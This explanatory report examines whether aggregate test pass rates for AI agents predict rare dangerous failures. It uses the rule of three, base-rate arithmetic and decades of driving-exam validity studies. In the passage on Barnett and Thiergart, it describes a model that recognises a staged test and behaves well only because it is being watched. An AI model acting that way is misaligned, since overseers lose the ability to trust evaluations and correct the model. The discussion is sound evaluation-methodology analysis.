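# Do aggregate behavioral evaluations of AI agents predict rare dangerous failures?

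## What a test score can say about a rare event

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company's internal systems. Before releasing an agent, its developer usually tests it on a set of tasks or staged scenarios and summarizes the results in one figure. This is called an aggregate behavioral evaluation. The most common figure is the pass rate, the share of tasks or runs that meet a stated criterion. Suppose an agent passes 98% of its tests, and the testers see no dangerous act in 1,000 runs. Customers will soon run it a million times a day. What can we infer from the tests about those million runs?

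We can learn very little about rare dangerous failures from a 98% pass rate. These are actions with severe consequences that occur in a very small share of uses, such as wiping a company's live database. A test task can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a program that did not compile or a form left half filled, so two agents with the same pass rate can differ widely in how often they fail dangerously. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, gives a small example. To pass, each skill had to complete at least 95 of 100 test episodes without a single safety abort. Twelve skills reached 95, but five of them failed on the abort rule alone. The researchers then ran four borderline skills on 300 new layouts. Their success rates were nearly identical, at 96–97%, but their abort rates fell into three groups: practically zero, about 1%, and 3–4%.

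This kind of calculation also requires a base rate and an exposure. The base rate is how often the event occurs in the whole population, or over all uses, before considering any test result. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could occur, such as miles driven or agent runs. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of events, so if a failure occurs in one run in 10,000 and there are a million runs a day, the expected number of failures is 100 a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives a larger example, in which more than a billion people run agents continuously and even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

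Exposure is harder to count for agents than for cars, because a run has no standard length. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of the company's coding agent lasted around 45 seconds, while one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The company could not reliably group actions into sessions for agents that customers had built on its models, so it counted single tool calls. Of 998,481 sampled calls, about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, as judged by an Anthropic model. Anthropic warned that its reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

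### Three claims a score may have to support

People cite test results in support of quite different claims, and evidence that would settle one of them may do nothing for another.

A *ranking claim* is a claim that one candidate is riskier than another. To support it, researchers have to follow many candidates with different scores and see whether the low scorers later cause more harm over similar exposure. A test's predictive validity is how closely its results correlate with the later outcome. A test can rank candidates well even if nobody knows how often any of them will fail.

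A *rate claim* is a claim that a failure occurs in less than a stated share of uses. Supporting one requires counting failures over a known number of runs, under conditions like those of real use. Ranking agents by safety is not enough, because the safest of ten may still be too dangerous to release.

Showing that a model's harm rate is low takes fewer prompts than showing that one model is safer than another. Kaur (2026) calculated how many each takes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, using prompts that try to draw harmful output from a model. If 299 prompts in a row draw none, an evaluator can put the model's harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one, 0.5% against 1%, takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, and the test would still miss the difference one time in five. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520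 such prompts, is big enough to show a rate below 1% but would detect the halving only 23% of the time.

An *effect claim* holds that requiring the test makes the world safer. Supporting it means comparing people or places that have the requirement with those that don't, ideally after assigning them at random. Predictive validity doesn't settle whether a test has this effect. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), a study of American driving exams, names three ways an exam could improve safety: it could keep the riskiest drivers off the road, push learners to practice more, or show them their weak points. An exam with no predictive validity could therefore still improve safety by getting learners to practice, while one that ranked drivers perfectly would keep nobody off the road if everybody passed. Drawing on earlier studies, the National Academies report that 97%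 of teenagers do pass within two attempts, and that about a third of newly licensed teenagers crash in their first year. They also found little evidence that current exams affect how much or how well learners practice.

### The rule of three

The rate claim has a simple piece of mathematics behind it. Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous failure on any one run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a long clean record would be. So look for the value of *p* at which the record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

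(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the result is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if no failure appears in *n* independent runs, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that it dates back at least to 1975 and that regulators still call for it when a side effect doesn't appear in a drug trial. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to surgeons' published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a major blood vessel injury. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

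For the agent with 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is 0.3%. At a million uses a day, there could still be up to 3,000 dangerous failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. The same calculation, using miles instead of runs, determines how far a self-driving car must be driven to show that it is safe.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that bound | Chance of so clean a record if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
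|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | practically 0% |

The rows for 520 and 2,100 match the sizes of two existing test suites that Kaur examined. The last column shows why a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. An agent that would fail a hundred times a day at full use has a nine-in-ten chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without failing. If a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, then 520 clean prompts lower the odds of the higher rate only from 1:1 to 0.77:1. Kaur calculates that when the rates in question are around 1 in 100,000, one failure among the 520 prompts provides about 266 times as much evidence as none.

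The 0.3% bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, not a forecast, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how far apart a bound and an estimate can be, using the example of a new contrast agent, the dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye, which no radiologist would expect. If we instead start by assuming that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old, and almost certainly less than five times as risky, the same 167 patients give an estimate of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%.

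Nearly all of that improvement comes from the starting assumption, which radiologists could base on long experience with a similar product. The developer of a new agent can get some evidence from the record of earlier agents, but a more capable model with new tools may fail in ways that its predecessors could not. The developer has to judge how much to rely on that record, and the 1,000 clean runs do not help with that judgment.

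The derivation also assumes that developers fix the number of runs in advance, which they seldom do. Instead, they test until something goes wrong, patch it, and start again. If the patches do nothing and the agent keeps failing in 0.3% of runs, each fresh start has a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 clean runs, so the developer will get a clean record after about twenty starts on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next run will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen in testing, much as an ecologist might estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever they decide to stop.

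When a dangerous task takes many steps, the risk implied by a test with no successes depends on whether the agent would keep its progress between attempts in practice. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails all forty times. If each failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

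### Why most alarms can be false

Rarity also means that most of the candidates a test flags as dangerous can be safe. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which would be respectable figures for a real test. Of 100,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged candidates are dangerous.

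This test ranks candidates by risk very well. A flagged candidate is almost 18 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, and a candidate who passes is about a tenth as likely. But an authority that barred everyone flagged would shut out 4,995 safe candidates to stop 90 dangerous ones, and 10 dangerous ones would still get through. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only means another day of testing. For half of the flagged candidates to be dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09%.

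Winkler and colleagues came to the subject through the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith. She was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives, for a disorder that affects roughly one child in 250,000. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gives a false alarm, and it had not yet given one. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the false-alarm rate puts that chance below 2%, while using their best estimate, 1 in 14,000, puts it at about 5%. An upper bound is reasonable to report but a poor input to further calculations, because here the supposedly cautious number made the illness look less likely than the best estimate did.

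### What the sums take for granted

This arithmetic holds only if the test cases resemble real use. If they don't, a test record with no failures may put no limit on the failure rate in real use, because the dangerous behavior could occur only in situations the tests never reach. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may look more like real attacks. Developers can also build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to predict rates of misbehavior directly in this way.

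The runs must also be independent, so a hundred repeats of the same ten tasks provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate tasks.

Someone must also recognize the failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a study reports no harms, they should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. If an agent copies a password into a log file that nobody reads, the run is recorded as clean. If the testers notice only half of the dangerous failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

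The system also has to stay the same. A new model version, an extra tool or a rewritten set of instructions makes a somewhat different agent, and the clean runs came from the old one. More testing before release cannot fully check these assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates hold only if the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, and that their tests do not check this condition.

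Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, raised this doubt early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations establish only lower bounds on what a system can do. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have an ability the testers did not find a way to bring out. In one benchmark on a common type of memory bug, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the bugs. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about testing how a system is inclined to behave. Testers can stage a chance to misbehave unobserved, and a model that takes it has shown that it is willing to misbehave,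 but a model that declines may have recognized the test. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of making sure that AI systems are safe.

The argument is strongest against claims about failure rates, especially when a system might behave differently under test. It is much weaker against claims about ranking, since a score that puts no bound on the failure rate might still separate safer agents from more dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart argue from principle and did not compare any scores with later incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar position and offers some evidence. It cites a study in which extra training to sound warm or empathetic made language models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. More generally,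 it concludes that nobody can yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

### Why driving exams are a useful comparison

Researchers have collected data for decades on whether one kind of short test, the driving exam, predicts rare harm. An examiner watches a candidate briefly and gives a score. Most of those who pass then drive for years, and licensing authorities keep records of their crashes. Researchers can check each of the three claims by linking the exam scores to the crash records. The National Academies describe current American licensing exams as "not strong predictors of driving safety", though both the exams and the studies of them vary.

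Crashes are rare per trip, even though a third of new teenage drivers crash within a year. If such a driver makes 1,000 trips in that year, the rate is about one crash per 3,000 trips. By the rule of three, an examiner who wanted to show by counting crashes that a driver's rate was no higher than that would need to observe 9,000 trips without a crash. Examiners instead count errors such as poor observation or a badly judged turn, and assume that people who make them will crash more often. Evaluators of AI agents make the same kind of assumption when they use a pass rate on ordinary tasks as a proxy for the rate of a much worse failure.

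Gavran describes a limit to this comparison in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*. Current AI systems would easily pass the exams that people take, but nobody would trust them for that reason alone. We trust a person who passes because we already know a lot about how people drive and what mistakes they make, so the exam only has to add a little evidence. An AI system can make stranger mistakes, so we learn less from the same performance. However, a developer can put an agent through thousands of exams, while a learner driver usually takes one or two.

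## Road-test scores and later crashes in the first American studies

In *The Relation of Licensing Test Scores to Subsequent Driver Performance*, McRae (1968) examined whether young people's scores on North Carolina's licensing exam were related to how they later drove. Between June 1964 and May 1965, the state licensed 70,889 people under 21. McRae sorted them by their driving records over the next two years, counting a crash as "at-fault" if the driver also faced a traffic charge for it.

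| Group | Record in the first two years | Drivers | Average points lost on the road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear record | No crashes or violations | 35,752 | 15.2 |
| Minor violation | One or two minor violations, no crashes | 6,248 | 15.2 |
| Accident | Two at-fault crashes, or one plus another major violation | 616 | 16.3 |

McRae left out the other 28,273 drivers, who fitted none of these groups. Many had middling records, such as one at-fault crash and nothing else serious, so leaving them out should have made any difference between good and bad drivers easier to find. McRae included the minor-violation group because a driver can keep a clear record by hardly driving, and the state did not know how far anyone drove. McRae assumed that people with a ticket or two drove more than people with none, which would make them a fairer comparison for the accident group.

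The analysis used 39 scores for each of 1,319 drivers. Of these, 37 came from the road test and covered things like left turns and use of the clutch, and the other two came from tests on road signs and traffic rules. A multivariate test, which compared the accident drivers with the others across all 39 scores at once, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .062). If the groups did not differ, a result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. The total road-test score did differ between the groups (p = .019), but the accident drivers had lost only about one point more than the others.

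McRae then reweighted the exam to try to separate the groups better. For each comparison between groups, McRae picked the items that best separated these drivers and calculated the weights that separated them most sharply. Such weights always look good on the drivers used to choose them, so McRae tested them on 438 others. The existing total score no longer separated the groups (p = .174), and neither did the weights from the overall comparison (p = .101). Of six more scores from narrower comparisons, three still separated their groups: clear records against accidents (p = .004), clear records against everyone else (p = .017), and accidents against everyone else (p = .049). Dividing the 5% limit by six, a common way to allow for six attempts, would leave only the comparison of clear records with accidents. The score that compared accident drivers with minor violators, which was supposed to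 allow for mileage, did not separate them (p = .386).

Even the most successful score would not have worked as a pass mark. In the new sample, 51% of the accident drivers scored beyond the cutoff McRae chose, but so did 36% of those with clear records. McRae rounded these to 50% and 35% and estimated the effect of failing everyone beyond the cutoff. Among the young drivers in those two groups, the state would fail 308 who later joined the accident group and about 12,500 who kept clear records, a ratio of about 1 to 40. Only 2.4% of those who failed would be accident drivers, compared with 1.7% of all the young drivers in the two groups. Atkins (1984) repeated this calculation in a review for Virginia, *The Relationship of Written Examination Performance to Safe Driving*, and predicted that public complaints would force the state to abandon such a policy.

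### Earlier results

Other researchers had reported their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of zero means that people with high scores have as many crashes, on average, as people with low ones. McRae cites three US Army studies from the Second World War, in which the correlations between road tests and accidents were .01, .03 and −.04. Goldstein, who had collected these results, called road tests "extremely dubious as measures of safe driving".

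The reweighted North Carolina score did little better. Under it, 50% of drivers with accidents and 35% of drivers with clear records failed, which gives a correlation of about .15 if the two groups are the same size. When drivers with accidents are given their actual share of 1.7%, the correlation is about .04.

In *A comparison of the driving records of 1100 operators* (1958), Campbell compared the licensing exams of 1,109 North Carolina drivers involved in fatal accidents in 1955 with those of 1,109 drivers chosen at random. According to McRae, only 3 of the 36 exam items differed significantly between the groups: parallel parking and the signals for two of the left turns. At the 5% significance level, about two items would differ by chance. Campbell was more hopeful, concluding that the drivers in fatal accidents had done somewhat worse on parts of the licensing procedure and that such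 drivers show signs of trouble in advance. Lauer, a driving researcher at Iowa State University, suggested cutting the skills part of the exam down to parallel parking. North Carolina instead dropped parallel parking a few years before McRae's study, so nobody could check there whether parking scores still differed between the groups.

Most of the studies of written exams that Atkins reviewed found that the exams could not identify unsafe drivers either. In one, researchers gave a four-hour written exam to six professional drivers who had each gone 20 years without a preventable accident, and five scored "average" to "poor".

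### How often a second test gives the same result

A road test cannot predict crashes well if the same driver gets different results from one week to the next. In late 1998, Baughan and Simpson measured the reliability of the British road test by inviting learners at 20 test centers to take a second, free test with a different examiner a few days after their first. Candidates needed to pass only one of the two tests, and neither they nor the second examiner heard how the first had gone until the second was over. *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (De Winter and Kovácsová, 2016) describes the experiment, in which 366 people took part.

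| | Passed second test | Failed second test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed first test** | 80 | 57 |
| **Failed first test** | 75 | 154 |

Only 64% of test-takers got the same result on both road tests. If examiners had passed people at random at the same rates, the results would have matched 52% of the time. The correlation between the two results was .25, and 42% of those who passed the first test failed the second.

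De Winter and Kovácsová point to differences between examiners, changes in people's alertness, and traffic that varies from one drive to the next. The US Army Adjutant General's Office had already described the first problem in its *Report of the Study of Tests of Army Truck Drivers at Fort Bragg* (1941), where some examiners gave far too many good ratings and others far too many poor ones. Of the 3,835 men tested there, the analysts kept only the 1,454 whose five examiners had rated in line with the overall pattern.

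More testing would help. If one test has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* comparable tests:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Raising .25 to .8 takes twelve tests of 35 minutes each, or seven hours of driving. That is impractical for every learner driver.

### How much of a crash record is chance

Crash records are also a poor measure of how dangerous a driver is, because many bad drivers go years without a crash and some careful ones are hit by somebody else. The usual model of this comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. *Accident Proneness* (Haight, 2001) gives the accident counts of 647 women who worked on six-inch shells in early 1918. They averaged 0.47 accidents each. If they had all been equally at risk, the counts should have followed a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events that occur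 at a constant average rate. It predicts 406 women with no accidents and 8 with three or more, but the actual numbers were 447 and 26.

Greenwood and Yule proposed an explanation in 1920: each woman's accidents were random, but some women had higher average rates than others. Bates and Neyman, in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, set out the same assumptions for accidents in general. For drivers, let λ be the number of crashes that a particular driver can expect over some period. The probability that this driver has exactly *k* crashes is

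P(*k* | λ) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

and λ varies from driver to driver. This is the mixed-Poisson model. If λ follows a gamma distribution, the counts for all drivers together follow the negative binomial distribution, which Kwong, Kuan and Peck (1976), in *Longitudinal Study of California Driver Accident Frequencies I*, found to fit a set of three-year crash counts well.

Now imagine a perfect exam that reveals every driver's λ. It still could not predict the crash counts exactly, because drivers with the same λ have different luck. Let *m* be the average number of crashes per driver and *v* the variance of the counts. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so luck contributes *m* to the variance, and differences between drivers contribute the remaining *v* − *m*. The correlation between λ and the crash count is the square root of the drivers' share:

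*r*max = √((*v* − *m*)/*v*) = √(1 − *m*/*v*)

Gebers and Peck (2000), in *Using Traffic Conviction Correlates to Identify High Accident-Risk Drivers*, report that California drivers averaged 0.1515 crashes over three years, with a standard deviation of 0.4140. This gives a variance of 0.1714 and a highest possible correlation of .34, so even perfect knowledge of every driver's risk would explain only 12% of the variance in crashes. A driver with twice the average expected number of crashes (λ) would have a 74% chance of going three years without one, compared with 86% for an average driver. Gebers and Peck also cite an earlier analysis by Peck, McBride and Coppin (1971), which put the ceiling at .37 for three-year crash counts and at .52 for traffic convictions, which are more common.

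This ceiling depends on the model being right. Haight notes that the negative binomial would also arise if everyone started with the same risk and each accident made another more likely. The model also treats each driver's rate as fixed. *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* tested whether drivers' relative rates stay stable. Data from California were consistent with stable rates, but a larger data set from North Carolina was inconsistent with them. If rates change, an exam at the start of a driving career will predict later crashes less well than the formula allows.

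### Putting the two kinds of noise together

An unreliable test and a chancy crash record each shrink the correlation that researchers observe. The attenuation formula combines them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability) × *r*max

The true correlation here is the one between what the test is trying to measure and the driver's real crash risk. Suppose that it is a perfect 1. With the British test reliability of .25 and the California ceiling of .37, the observed correlation would be

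1 × √.25 × .37 ≈ .19

So scores on a road test that measured exactly the right thing would still correlate only .19 with crashes over three years. The .19 is an illustration rather than an estimate for any real exam, because the two figures behind it come from different populations. The .25 comes from pass-or-fail results for British learners in 1998, and the .37 comes from a group of already licensed Californians decades before that.

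The ceiling also falls as the outcome gets rarer. The table below applies the formula to Gebers and Peck's crash figures, assuming each driver's crash rate stays constant and the rarer crashes are spread among drivers in the same proportions as all crashes.

| Outcome | Average per driver | Highest correlation, perfect test | Highest correlation, test reliability of .25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes over 30 years | 1.5 | .75 | .38 |
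| All crashes over 3 years | 0.15 | .34 | .17 |
| All crashes over 1 year | 0.05 | .20 | .10 |
| Crashes 100 times as rare, over 3 years | 0.0015 | .04 | .02 |

Relative to the rest, the riskiest drivers are just as risky in the last row as in the other rows. The correlation is tiny only because almost nobody has such a crash, even among the riskiest drivers.

### Who gets a license, and how far they drive

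These calculations leave out people who fail the exam, because they do not get licenses and nobody learns how often they would have crashed. This causes restriction of range, the weakening of a correlation when the people compared are very alike. A North Carolina examiner could deduct up to 174 points, but McRae reports totals from 0 to 30, and on most items more than 80% of the drivers had the top rating. Learners also narrow the range by choosing when to apply. De Winter and Kovácsová explain that very poor drivers tend to keep practicing, and that people probably apply when they are just good enough to pass.

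A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the correlation among all applicants is *r*, and the scores of those who pass are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation among those who pass is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If licensed drivers' scores are half as spread out as those of all applicants, a correlation of .19 falls to about .09. An exam that kept the worst drivers off the road would therefore look less predictive, and Peck later argued that requiring a test makes its validity harder to detect in this way.

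Differences in mileage also make crashes harder to predict from a road test. TRL's *The Accident Liability of Car Drivers*, a British survey of about 18,500 people, found that a driver's expected number of crashes depended mainly on mileage, age and experience. In the mixed-Poisson model, λ is a driver's risk per year, not per mile, so some of the variation between drivers reflects how much they drive. Even a perfect test of skill would miss that part and fall short of the ceiling. If people who do well on the exam go on to drive more, they may also have as many crashes as everyone else despite being safer on each trip. In North Carolina, 1.5% of the young men were in the accident group but only 0.09% of the young women, and McRae could not tell how much of that gap was due to men driving more.

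### What a correlation near zero can show

The early studies give good reason not to rely on one road test to identify drivers who will crash. A licensing authority has to use the test it has, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the correlation is low because of the examiners, the role of luck in crashes or the choice of maneuvers. McRae's ratio of 40 good drivers failed for each bad one would be equally unacceptable in each case.

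Driving skill could still be related to crashes despite these results. With the British and California figures, a true correlation of .5 would appear as about .09, and restriction of range or differences in mileage could lower the observed correlation further. A study would need about 900 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .09.

Noise shrinks a correlation but does not remove it, so a good test should still show some relationship with crashes in a large enough sample. But the three Army correlations average zero, and McRae found a gap of about one point between drivers with very different records. The examiners may well also have been watching for the wrong things.

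Psychologists had a similar dispute about accident proneness, the idea that some people have a lasting tendency to have accidents. According to Haight, they spent some thirty years looking for a test of it and never found one that correlated strongly with individuals' accidents. By the late 1950s most serious researchers had dropped the idea, though Haight suspects that accident proneness exists but can't be measured. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2009), in *Bus accident record; The return of accident proneness*, object that earlier studies drew their conclusions without allowing for how little accident counts vary.

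When a predictor fails on a rare outcome, testing it on a more common one can help show whether the predictor is useless or the outcome is too noisy. *The Young Driver Follow-up Study* (Harrington, 1971) followed 13,915 Californians who got their licenses at 16 or 17. Biographical facts, such as high school citizenship grades, predicted traffic convictions moderately well over the next four years. The same kind of information was too weakly related to crashes to identify accident-prone drivers before licensing. Convictions and crashes have partly different causes, so chance may not fully explain why crashes were harder to predict, but the biographical facts were clearly related to how people would drive.

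A study of ordinary size is too small to show whether a test predicts rarer harms. In the table's last row, a test with a reliability of .25 that measured exactly the right thing would correlate only .02 with the outcome. Researchers would need to follow roughly 24,000 drivers to have an 80% chance of telling it apart from a useless test.

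## Two attempts to cut crashes through better test performance

In the early American studies, researchers checked whether people with low road-test scores later had more crashes. Two later projects tested whether improving people's driving, as measured by a road test, would prevent crashes. In DeKalb County, Georgia, the federal government paid to train teenagers to a higher standard. In California, the state made its road test longer and harder to pass. Both projects tested an effect claim, so the relevant comparison is between the number of crashes with the program and the number there would have been without it.

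### The DeKalb County experiment

By 1967, about 1.3 million American high school students were enrolled in driver education, and most published studies credited the courses with reducing crashes. But many of those studies compared students who chose to take a course with students who did not. Farmer and Wells (2015) explain in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* that those who took a course were more often girls, came from richer families and later drove fewer miles, so they would probably have had fewer crashes anyway.

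The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tried to settle the matter with a randomized experiment that ran from 1977 to 1981 and cost more than $4 million. According to *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009), the project identified more than 1,700 driving behaviors, had safety experts rate how critical each was, and built a course around those with high or moderate ratings. The course took about 70 hours and combined classroom lessons, a simulator, a closed driving range and public roads, including some night driving. A second course took about 20 hours, only one of them on the road, and taught little beyond what students needed to pass the licensing test. The same specially recruited instructors taught both.

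The researchers randomly assigned 16,338 students to the long course, the short course or no course. They first sorted the students by sex, grades and family background so that the three groups would match. Students assigned no course could still learn from parents, friends or a commercial driving school. All the students had said they wanted a license as soon as possible.

De Winter and Kovácsová give the main results, which come from the original report by Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983).

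| | Long course | Short course | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 5,464 | 5,430 | 5,444 |
| Correct behaviors on a road test | 68.75% | 64.82% | 62.10% |
| Students with a license within six months | 70.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Crashes per licensed driver, first six months of driving | 0.1021 | 0.1010 | 0.1221 |
| Crashes per assigned student, up to December 1981 | 0.3776 | 0.3611 | 0.3643 |
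| Assigned students with at least one crash | 28.61% | 26.46% | 26.75% |

Students from the long course did best on the 30-minute road test. They also beat the short-course students on a written test, averaging 48 correct answers out of 56 against 44. The road-test averages come from only 459 students, all already licensed, so part of the road-test gap may reflect differences in which students had a license by then.

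The crash results depend on whom we count. Among students who finished their course and got a license, those from the long course had 16% fewer crashes in their first six months than drivers with no course, and those from the short course had 17% fewer. Stock and colleagues reported this as a statistically significant short-term effect. But when they counted everyone they had assigned, including students who dropped out or never got a license, the average number of crashes did not differ significantly between the groups, and the long-course group had the highest average. A larger share of the long-course group also had at least one crash (28.61%, compared with 26.75% for no course), and a simple comparison of those shares gives a p-value of about .03.

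### Crashes per driver and crashes per student

A course can make each driver safer and still leave the number of crashes unchanged, because it can also put more drivers on the road:

crashes per student = share of students who drive × crashes per driver

By the figures in the table, 706 of every 1,000 students in the long-course group have a license, and at 0.1021 crashes each they have 72 crashes. In the group with no course, 588 of every 1,000 have a license, and at 0.1221 crashes each they also have 72. This is only an illustration, since the crash figures for the two courses leave out students who did not finish, but it shows how 16% fewer crashes per licensed driver can fail to reduce total crashes when more students get licenses.

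In 1986, Lund, Williams and Zador reanalyzed the experiment, adjusting for students' grades and sex and their parents' education and occupation. Being assigned to the long course rather than no course made a student 16% more likely to get a license, 11% more likely to crash and 8% more likely to be cited for a violation. The effect on licensing might have been larger in an ordinary high school, because the experiment admitted only students who already wanted a license quickly.

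The lower crash rate per driver may not show that the courses taught safer driving. Random assignment made the three groups alike, but the students then decided whether to finish the course and when to get a license. The six-month comparison included 65% of the students assigned to the long course, 62% of those assigned to the short one and 76% of those assigned to neither. About 65% of the course graduates in this comparison had high grades, compared with 60% of the drivers with no course. The drivers with no course also drove more. In telephone surveys, those who had driven the day before reported an average of 25 miles, compared with 21 miles for students from the long course, a gap of 16%, the same as the gap in crashes. Williams and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the 1986 reanalysis, think that the groups probably had different reasons for getting a license. The courses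 may have led students with less need to drive to get one.

A later experiment by Farmer and Wells shows how misleading this kind of selection can be. They offered a free 90-minute course on avoiding skids to 1,481 randomly chosen young graduates of a Maryland driving school, and 234 took it. The whole group that received the offer had 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days, almost the same as the 8.6 among graduates who never received it. Within the offered group, those who took the course had 6.7, about a quarter less than the 9.1 among those who turned it down or did not show up. Because the course takers chose to attend, their lower rate alone is not evidence that the course helped them. They had only 12 crashes, however, so the experiment cannot rule out that it did.

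In DeKalb, students who took the long course scored four points higher on the road test than those who took the short course, and had more than three times as much instruction. Yet the two groups had practically the same number of crashes per driver in their first six months of driving. If better test performance made drivers safer, the long-course students should have had fewer. Williams and colleagues say that nobody has satisfactorily explained this, and that it makes even the favorable per-driver result hard to credit to the training.

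Raymond Peck, who directed research at California's Department of Motor Vehicles, interpreted the experiment differently over time. In *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education* (1996), he concluded that the training had brought no safety benefit and had increased teenage accidents by getting students licensed earlier. By 2011, according to de Winter and Kovácsová, Peck saw evidence of a small reduction in crashes per licensed driver, detectable for up to 18 months, and considered it debatable which of the two measures to use. He also pointed out that many places had since introduced graduated licensing, which requires all new drivers to complete a period of supervised and then restricted driving. If nobody can get a full license early, a course has less opportunity to increase how much students drive. Some jurisdictions lost this advantage by letting course graduates leave the restrictions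 early, and Farmer and Wells cite studies in which that raised crash rates.

Other researchers still take the per-driver result seriously. In *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025) cite what they call the most rigorous reanalysis, which found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months of licensed driving. They argue that these months matter especially because drivers' crash risk is higher then than at any other time in their lives.

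A parent whose daughter will start driving at seventeen regardless wants to know about crashes per driver, while a county deciding whether to offer a course wants to know about crashes per student. The county may also value the mobility that teenagers gain from an earlier license. The per-student comparison is the stronger evidence because only it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. It does not rule out a modest benefit, because the researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 15%.

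Exposure can also make a requirement look worse than it is. In 1993, Louisiana began requiring a 26-hour course, costing several hundred dollars, for anyone who wanted a license at 15. Those who waited until 16 needed only six hours. About a third fewer 15-year-olds got licenses. Williams and colleagues report that crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11–20%, while crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose. The law reduced crashes mainly by keeping young people from driving.

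Later randomized trials of driver training gave no clearer evidence that it reduces crashes. In Australia, about 800 young men took one of three kinds of training or none. The trained men knew more about traffic law and safety but had just as many collisions. A trial with 788 students in New Zealand also found no difference. In Sweden, learners who had professional lessons as well as practice with their parents had more collisions in the first year, fewer in the second, and about the same number overall. Trials with only several hundred people could easily miss a moderate effect. The most encouraging result comes from Denmark, which introduced a new system of mandatory training in 1986. Crashes fell by 35% among the drivers it affected, compared with 17% among older drivers, but this was not a randomized trial.

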